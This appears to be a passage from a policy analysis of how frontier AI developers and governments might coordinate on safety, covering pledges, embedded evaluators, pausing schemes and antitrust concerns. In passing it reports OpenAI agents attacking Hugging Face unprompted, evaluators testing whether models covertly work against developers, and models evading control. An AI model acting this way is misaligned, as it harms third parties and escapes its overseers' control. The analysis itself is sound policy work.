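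A regulator that knew the exact risk could get the same result as voluntary commitments by imposing penalties only when needed. Voluntary commitments don't require the regulator to know the risk exactly, which makes them useful for a new technology.

Two features of the model make this advantage look larger than it would be for the most dangerous AI. First, in the model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. At a 20% risk, two developers that cut corners earn 20% more than two careful ones. But if a disaster also harmed the rest of the world by as much as the prize is worth, cutting corners would produce 10% less total benefit than being careful, so leaving developers free to take the risk would be a mistake.

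Second, the model has only two developers in each race, so an enforcer can be careful with one rival and cut corners against the next. A real developer racing nine rivals at once builds much the same system against all of them, so if it is careful because five have signed, the other four benefit too. Han and colleagues expect a race among more than two developers to behave similarly, but they leave commitments among larger groups to future work. Until someone tests such commitments, Barrett's results are a reason to expect more holdouts than the two-player model predicts.

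### Access to AI as a reward for joining

A coalition can give outsiders a better reason to join by offering something that only members receive. When a treaty benefits even those who don't sign it, Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking it to cooperation on technology, as long as little of the technology leaks to outsiders.

In the original example, suppose each member also receives shared technology worth 1.6. A fourth developer would then get 3.1 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it would join. The same is true for each developer after it. Once all ten are members, each gets 9.1 and would get 9 by leaving. But if outsiders can obtain half the technology's benefit without joining, the fourth developer would get 3.8 by staying out, so it wouldn't join.

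*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses this kind of exchange between states. Countries with the most advanced AI could make access to its benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement. They could share computing power and other resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Without such rewards, a country may stay out for fear that the rules would prevent it from building its own AI industry.

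*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines this offer with a penalty. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems and the means of building them from non-members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. The proposal relies on the chip supply chain having few suppliers. O'Keefe reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

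The reward has to be something a country could not get otherwise. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries in January 2025, so conditional access to a similar product would offer little. China may also provide technology with fewer conditions. The coalition would need to offer something scarcer, such as subsidised computing power or help in adapting systems to local needs.

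O'Keefe warns that a country could join the coalition, receive benefits that the other members cannot take back, such as chips or a copy of a model, and then leave with them. The coalition could prevent this by giving members access to chips and models only through data centres it controls. But it could then cut off a member that had kept its promises, just as the leader could cut off a laggard that relies on its interface. This danger would be smaller if members were entitled to access until an independent body found a breach, provided that the body also had some control over the data centres.

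Conditions can also be too demanding. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of forbidding a recipient to develop competing models and requiring it to use only the provider's cloud services. Such terms could keep the recipient dependent, and laggards already suspect that this is the purpose of safety rules. O'Keefe would therefore have recipients take the lead in deciding which benefits they want, with options including cash, training and access to models.

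The United States has some early experience with conditional access through its chip policy, although the policy's main purpose has been to keep chips from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip shipments to some of them. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports that the semiconductor industry and others complained that the system was unrealistic and unenforceable.

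The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips to make deals with countries that might side with either power. It warned that excessive controls would cut American companies off from foreign markets, and that removing most controls would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. A coalition that used chips to reward safety would face the same trade-off.

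A July 2025 paper from CNAS, an American security think tank, shows how easily such an offer can serve the leader's own interests. It proposed giving partners useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less advanced computing power of their own. It also called for safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States. A laggard could reasonably see this as a plan to keep it behind, even if the accompanying safety rules were sound.

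Countries that dislike one coalition's terms might form another. In the simple climate models that the economists Carraro and Siniscalco review, a single agreement among all countries never forms when countries are free to propose rival ones. Fifteen identical countries might split into groups of nine and six, or into five groups of three. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest aiming for more than one agreement, though they call the extension to unequal countries very preliminary. For AI, an American-led and a Chinese-led group could each bind its own members, but the two groups would still need a deal to avoid racing each other.

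### Developers that stay outside

Whether a coalition is worth having without the holdouts depends on how dangerous each holdout is. Suppose every unrestrained developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 40% with ten such developers, 30% with seven, and 5% with one, so an agreement among nine of the ten would remove most of the danger. But if each had a 90% chance, a single holdout would leave the risk at 90%, and restraint by the other nine would do little more than delay a catastrophe.

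MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a view close to the second case. Its governance team proposes an international halt to superintelligence and accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's caution. The team says holdouts also do harm less directly, by making monitoring more expensive, attracting researchers from member countries and giving members somewhere to hide forbidden work. Companies outside the agreement can also undercut those that pay for safety, which gives those companies a reason to lobby their governments against joining.

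Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would offer outsiders supervised access to its computers, and give poorer countries technical help and a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Countries that still refused to join would lose access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its large computing clusters, so that it could not collect the benefits of membership and then race.

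These measures would be much stronger if China joined. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no other country could realistically produce the most advanced AI hardware. If China stayed out, it could keep developing its own chip industry and might supply other holdouts. Getting a few countries with chips or leading developers to join therefore matters more than the total number of signatories.

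Open-weight developers are harder to deal with because they share their models with everyone, including other holdouts. A member government can ban its own companies from publishing a dangerous model, but it cannot recall one that a foreign developer has released. An import ban on AI services does not stop people from downloading a model and running it themselves. Chip controls would still limit how many copies outsiders could run and how quickly they could train a successor, at least until better algorithms reduced the need for chips.

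Open-weight models also reduce the value of the coalition's reward, because a country that refused to join could get a free alternative a few months later. If the members slowed down and open-weight developers did not, that wait would shorten further, and the agreement would weaken one of its own main incentives. The coalition could compensate by offering computing power, which cannot be copied, instead of models, or by persuading the leading open-weight developers to join first.

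If neither rewards nor sanctions can stop a project, MIRI proposes escalating to cyberattacks and, eventually, to seizing or destroying hardware. The threat of this could deter a weak holdout that expects the coalition to find its computers, but a stronger one might hide its work or hurry to finish before an attack. MIRI acknowledges that members may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not sure they can stop such a project.

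## What leading AI developers have promised

Most of the safety promises AI companies have made are announcements by a single company of what it will do, perhaps with a condition attached, which its rivals don't sign. To judge what such a promise is worth, a rival needs to know what would trigger it, who could tell whether the company had kept it, what consequences the company would face for breaking it, and what a weaker competitor would gain.

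### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Only a developer that is behind would have to keep this promise, but it could still be very valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a leader whose rival had credibly committed to drop out could take complete precautions and still win, instead of running a 75% risk of disaster.

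But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and it set no penalty for breaking the clause. The trigger is also hard to apply when leads are short. Suppose two developers are five months apart, as OpenAI and Google were in Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026. By the time one has an even chance of succeeding within two years, the other's chance is nearly as good, and neither has an obvious duty to give way.

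OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reports that the company's new principles of April 2026 omit it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that month that the remedy for a dangerous contest over AGI was to share it widely, so that nobody controlled it alone. The old charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so the clause's status is unclear. Either way, a rival could not have relied on the clause, because OpenAI was free to change its principles just as the promise was becoming relevant.

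### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

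This condition makes the promise easier to keep, since Anthropic does not have to let a rival overtake it. But it also means the promise does not apply in close races, which are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while a leader that is very far ahead would be careful even without a promise.

Anthropic was about a week behind OpenAI in mid-2026 by Epoch AI's figures, so it had no lead to give up. Its unreleased models may have been further ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an October statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. If he is right, Anthropic gave up some of its lead for caution. But its rivals could not have checked whether the condition for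 a pause was met, because they did not know how large the lead was.

A weaker rival would gain time from such a pause without promising anything in return. It would also have a reason to hurry, since Anthropic could resume once the gap had closed.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. According to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's later essay, relays the company's argument that stopping alone would only change who was in front.

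Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted a credible way for the labs to show they had slowed. The company cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main treaty in 1987 as rough equals, and each let the other's inspectors in to count missiles, which are much easier to identify than forbidden training runs. Even so, the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

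The June statement resembles the conditional commitment that can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Anthropic did not bind itself. The wording Fortune quotes requires several labs to stop, not all of them. Tech Trenches reads it more strictly, calling it a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep because one rival will always refuse. Because the wording is vague about how many labs must stop, a developer that stopped could not be sure it had done enough to oblige Anthropic to follow, so the statement gives it little reason to go first.

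Anthropic also did not offer its rivals anything in return for stopping. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), another blog post, points out that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company already earning billions, because its revenue would continue. If every company paused on the same terms, the leader would keep its customers and its rivals would remain behind.

### Three steps for pacing the frontier

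In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He used *pacing* to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm it, not that training should halt.

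He proposed three steps, which did not have to follow a strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
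3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second needs the agreement of other companies and the third needs China's.

Fudenberg and Koh's results support starting with inspection, but only if rivals accept it too, so Anthropic's unconditional offer might have achieved nothing.

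OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, matched its promise almost at once. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call to slow down, but he thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Rivals would then know even less about how far ahead the leader was.

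Amodei relies on imitation more than on bargaining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. This can spread a rule that requires little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a rule that would make a company fall behind its competitors, because the company would lose more by adopting the rule than it would gain in recruits.

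The September essay offers weaker rivals no compensation. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure the leader's shareholders, but weaker rivals fear that the leader will keep its advantage. Alberto Romero's blog post, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. President Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins altogether.

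### How much access the evaluators received

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each then published its findings. Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well on tests of whether users could get around their safety training. Because the tests covered only public models, neither company could have learned from them what the other was still building.

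Embedded evaluators can see unreleased work. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers' access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can disclose any removal and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

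Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was a more awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the firm and is paying for its work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. A rival has good reason to agree with the letter, since it would be relying on a report by a firm that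 could lose money by displeasing Anthropic.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

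- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
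- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Mowshowitz welcomes this work but does not think it fulfils Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task Amodei listed. The three dismissed researchers also consider the agreements a retreat. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms it published support their view. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

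The missing task matters most for an agreement between rivals. An evaluator who studies a single training run cannot tell Anthropic whether OpenAI has slowed down elsewhere, and a company with something to hide could wait for a six-week visit to end. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to what an agreement would need, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving fully employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control.

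Publishing findings can also encourage rivals to race. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A rival that believes this has more reason to race now, because the lead may soon grow. Publishing reassures a rival that is behind only if it also shows that the leader is holding back.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks take those supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties. METR can threaten Anthropic only with publicity. Bad publicity would hurt a company that recruits on its reputation for safety, but a company that cared less about its reputation could accept it.

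### A wait of 14 days

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities until 14 days after training it. He recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

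The wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than two weeks. If a new model made research 20% faster than its predecessor does, 14 days without it would lose Anthropic the equivalent of 2.8 days' work at the old speed, and 90 days would lose it 18. The loss would be much greater if a new model could build its successor by itself, which is the case Amodei wants to guard against.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that Amodei's offer is absurdly small. He supposes that only six more generations of models lie between runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add only 12 weeks. He compares Amodei to someone driving near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

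Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the training delay, because nobody outside saw the original date. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The complaint about the delay may be too strong, since METR's researchers have worked inside the company since October and could probably check the dates if their assignment covered it. The same blog post mentions another safeguard, a stock-market filing of 26 October in which Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A company that lies in such a filing risks legal penalties, but securities law would not require Anthropic to keep waiting if it changed its mind and said so.

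Neither the wait nor the delay depends on what rivals do, so they go further than the June statement in that respect, though they commit Anthropic to much less. The November essay also makes the June promise less certain. Amodei now calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that it could not. He also asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that included every relevant party. Until Amodei answers, rivals cannot know whether Anthropic would still join a pause on the terms it set in June.

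### The White House accord and the Standards Authority

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Bills in Congress that would make audits and incident reports compulsory had not become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

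The accord brought in companies that had made no such promise before, but it may have weakened an existing one. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators in November, it said it was fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. A company can satisfy the accord with an external auditor who lacks an employee's access. A company can therefore use a joint promise with modest terms as cover for retreating from a stricter one it made alone.

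Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies now intend to proceed without the government and hope to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). These reports do not support claims that the authority already exists.

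The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers. FINRA has power over its members because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA can fine a member or expel it from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. An AI authority without government backing could not require developers to join or stop an expelled developer from selling its models. The members could create a penalty themselves, for example by depositing money that the authority would keep after a breach. Without some such penalty, a developer could leave as soon as a rule became expensive.

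The three founders would also write the first rules, and a smaller developer would need a reason to accept them. A vote on the authority's board might be one. FINRA's example doesn't show how many votes small members should have, or whether the authority could limit how fast they develop AI.

Vaguer promises attract more signatories. On 4 December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles III had hosted in Scotland. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) describes the launch as the King's second gathering of technology leaders in three months. Barrett's results on treaties suggest that companies sign general principles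 quickly because they give up little by doing so.

Some governments are beginning to add the penalties that these promises lack. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Australia's government announced in November that it would make independent evaluation compulsory for frontier developers. A parliamentary committee there later recommended giving evaluators employee-like access and introducing penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law, but if enacted they would stop companies operating in Australia from reducing their evaluators' access to suit themselves.

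### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Amodei's third step depends on governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described its aims before travelling to Shenzhen for a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

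The main result Bessent reported afterwards was an understanding that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Without an agreed text, each government can later give its own account of what it promised, and neither has a standard for accusing the other of a breach.

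The incident channel could help either country learn sooner of an accident in the other, if the other chooses to report it. It would not reveal deliberate cheating. The announced aims do not limit how fast either country develops AI, and Trump has said that the United States opposes any global regulation that would control or stifle the technology.

China, which is behind, would gain some knowledge of testing methods and earlier warning of accidents. The United States can safely share these, but they are probably not valuable enough to persuade China to show restraint. China most wants advanced American chips, but Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while pursuing safety talks, so he would be asking China to cooperate without offering them. The United States already licenses some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors. It could make further sales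 depend on verified safety commitments, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's suppliers eventually did with nuclear technology, but the dialogue's announced aims include no such exchange.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which a dangerous discovery by one developer stops the others as well. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and notifies the other developers, who pause theirs. They resume only after they have analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place. The scheme has four versions:

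- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- **A pausing agreement.** Developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause.
- **A shared auditor.** One auditor tests every member's models, and all members pause if any model fails.
- **Legal requirements.** The law obliges developers to test their models and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

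Whether a failed test stops one developer or both affects the leader and the laggard differently. Suppose the leader is five months ahead when its newest model fails a test, and the problem takes three months to fix. Its lead falls to two months if it stops alone but stays at five if both stop. The leader therefore has less reason to hide a bad result when others will stop too. The laggard would have to stop because of a model it had not built, and would want something in return.

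The companies' promises fall well short of this scheme. For each promise, the table gives the condition, who can check it, and what the promise offers a weaker rival.

| Promise | When it applies | Who can check | What a weaker rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI first | OpenAI decides | Nothing, since OpenAI would help the project ahead |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead | Outsiders cannot see the full lead | Time to catch up |
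| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Several labs in several countries also stop | Nobody yet | No compensation for stopping |
| Embedded evaluators | Now, at Anthropic and, with less access, at OpenAI | The evaluators, within their agreed access | Some published findings |
| White House accord | Now, for companies that choose to comply | Auditors that the companies select | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | After it trains each new frontier model | Possibly METR | A few days at most |

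Most of these promises are closest to Alaga and Schuett's first version, because only public pressure enforces them. Anthropic, in its June statement, and Amodei, in his second step, both call for something like the second version, which no group of developers has adopted. Competition law is one obstacle, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

The third version may be closer to happening than it looks. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one auditor sees unreleased systems at the two companies that lead the field. Coordinated pausing would require the companies to let METR apply the same tests to both and to agree that both would stop if either failed. METR would need to tell OpenAI only that Anthropic's model had failed, not how it worked. At present, neither company has to do anything if the other fails. Amodei wrote that every developer should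 act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but he left each to decide what that meant.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is an example of the fourth version, although a date would trigger it instead of a failed test. It could also include a concession to laggards, depending on its wording. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If Congress applied the same wording to the industry's frontier, the wait would apply only to whoever was ahead, and laggards could use their new models at once. If those models sped up research by 20%, a 90-day wait would let a laggard recover up to 18 days in each generation. If the law instead made every large developer wait, the gap would stay about the same, and a laggard would accept the rule only if it valued the added safety enough.

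## When shared rules protect the leader from competition

A leading developer may benefit from a rule that binds every developer, even if the rule raises its own costs, so its support for the rule isn't necessarily a sacrifice. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its rivals enough. The rivals sell less, and the market price goes up. If the price rises by more than the dominant firm's cost per unit does, the firm's profit can increase.

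The two economists compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to ruin a competitor. Predatory pricing loses money at once and may never earn it back, whereas raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market. Their examples include compulsory product standards and industry-wide wage agreements, which hurt the firms that depend most on labour.

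### A compliance cost that raises the leader's profit

Suppose a leader and a laggard sell similar AI services. Each unit costs the leader 10 and the laggard 40 to provide, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm chooses the quantity that maximizes its profit, given what the other sells. The leader sells 40 units and the laggard 10, at a price of 50, so the leader makes a profit of 1,600 and the laggard 100.

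A new rule then requires every developer to have a safety-testing team, which costs 150 regardless of the developer's size. The laggard would lose 50 by staying, so it leaves. The leader now sells 45 units at a price of 55 and earns 1,875 after paying for its team.

| Rule | Price | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Fixed cost of 80 each | 50 | 1,520 | 20 |
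| Fixed cost of 150 each | 55 | 1,875 | 0 (leaves) |
| 3 per unit for both | 52 | 1,521 | 81 |
| 3 per unit for the leader, 9 for the laggard | 54 | 1,681 | 25 |

The leader gains from any fixed cost between 100 and 425. Below 100, the laggard stays and both firms pay the cost. The last row shows Salop and Scheffman's point that the leader can gain without anyone leaving, because the price rises by 4 while the leader's cost rises by only 3.

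The rule can be worth having even though it enriches the leader. Under the fixed cost of 150, customers lose about 238 and the two firms together gain 175, a net loss of about 63 before counting the safety benefit. If the rule removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost 10,000, the expected safety benefit is 100, which is more than the loss.

The leader could keep the laggard in business by paying 60 of the laggard's testing costs. The laggard would then earn 10 and stay, but the leader would earn 1,390, 485 less than if the laggard left. In most of the bargains described so far, the leader had to make concessions because the laggard could refuse to sign. A law binds the laggard whether it agrees or not, so a leader that can persuade a legislature has much less reason to offer its rivals anything.

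### The charge against the leading developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the leading developers the day after Amodei published his September essay. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called them "a cartel by any other name". He objected that a few dominant companies would write safety standards for everyone and decide how fast the technology advanced.

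Gomez accepts that AI is dangerous and needs guardrails. He wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and might have to pay to comply with any rules they obtain, so he has a reason to complain, but he could still be right.

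Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules, but it published no criteria by which others could qualify. He says there were still only three 25 years later. The Commission had recognised a few more, but mergers brought the number back down. Bond issuers also paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

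The two dangers in this history are that a closed list of approved evaluators keeps newcomers out, and that evaluators who depend on their clients' fees may be too lenient. Leniency would help the leader but would not burden a small developer. Anthropic's proposals only partly address these dangers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Published registration criteria would address the danger of a closed list, but evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient, because they would want their clients to hire them again.

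Andrew Ferguson made a similar charge on 15 September. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, but said he was giving his personal opinion. He did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers to entry "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He added that it "sure sounds like moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

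A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If costs are falling, newcomers are a greater threat to the leading developers, who then have more reason to want a barrier to entry. But lower costs make a private pact to slow down less profitable, because an outsider could take the members' customers.

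Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, replied that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption. He cited airlines as an industry whose members help one another with safety. Altman had also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

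These replies concern how much legal protection the companies need, not whether small developers could afford to follow the rules. Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this second question, because the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. A small company selling document software to banks is unlikely to build such a model. The periodic evaluations could burden it more than the government's power to block models, depending on which developers had to undergo them.

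### Telling a safety rule from an exclusionary one

A developer can sincerely want safety and also be glad to lose a competitor, so its motives are a poor guide to whether a rule serves safety or shields the developer from competition. Who bears the compliance costs is better evidence. A safety rule should cost developers most when their models are most capable of harm, and little otherwise. If a developer of harmless translation software pays as much to comply as a developer of autonomous hacking agents, the rule needs a justification other than safety.

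The leader's choice among equally safe versions of a rule is also evidence of its motives. In the example, the leader gains 275 from the fixed cost of 150 and loses 79 from a charge of 3 per unit. If both versions paid for equally good testing, a leader that lobbied for the fixed cost and against the charge would be hard to believe when it said it cared only about safety. Publishing its testing tools for free or helping to pay its rivals' costs would make a leader's claim more credible.

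Investigators can also look at who made the rule. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic electrical conduit in a code that many local governments adopt as law. Companies in the steel conduit business recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest steel conduit maker could be liable under antitrust law for this. Anyone can see from the recruiting that the vote was not an impartial judgement about fire safety, without having to settle how safe plastic conduit is.

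Once a rule is in force, regulators can compare what happens to prices, new entrants and accidents. When small developers leave the market because their systems failed a safety test, their exit is evidence that the rule works. But if they could not afford a test their systems would have passed, the rule is excluding competitors without making anyone safer, and the regulator should find a cheaper test.

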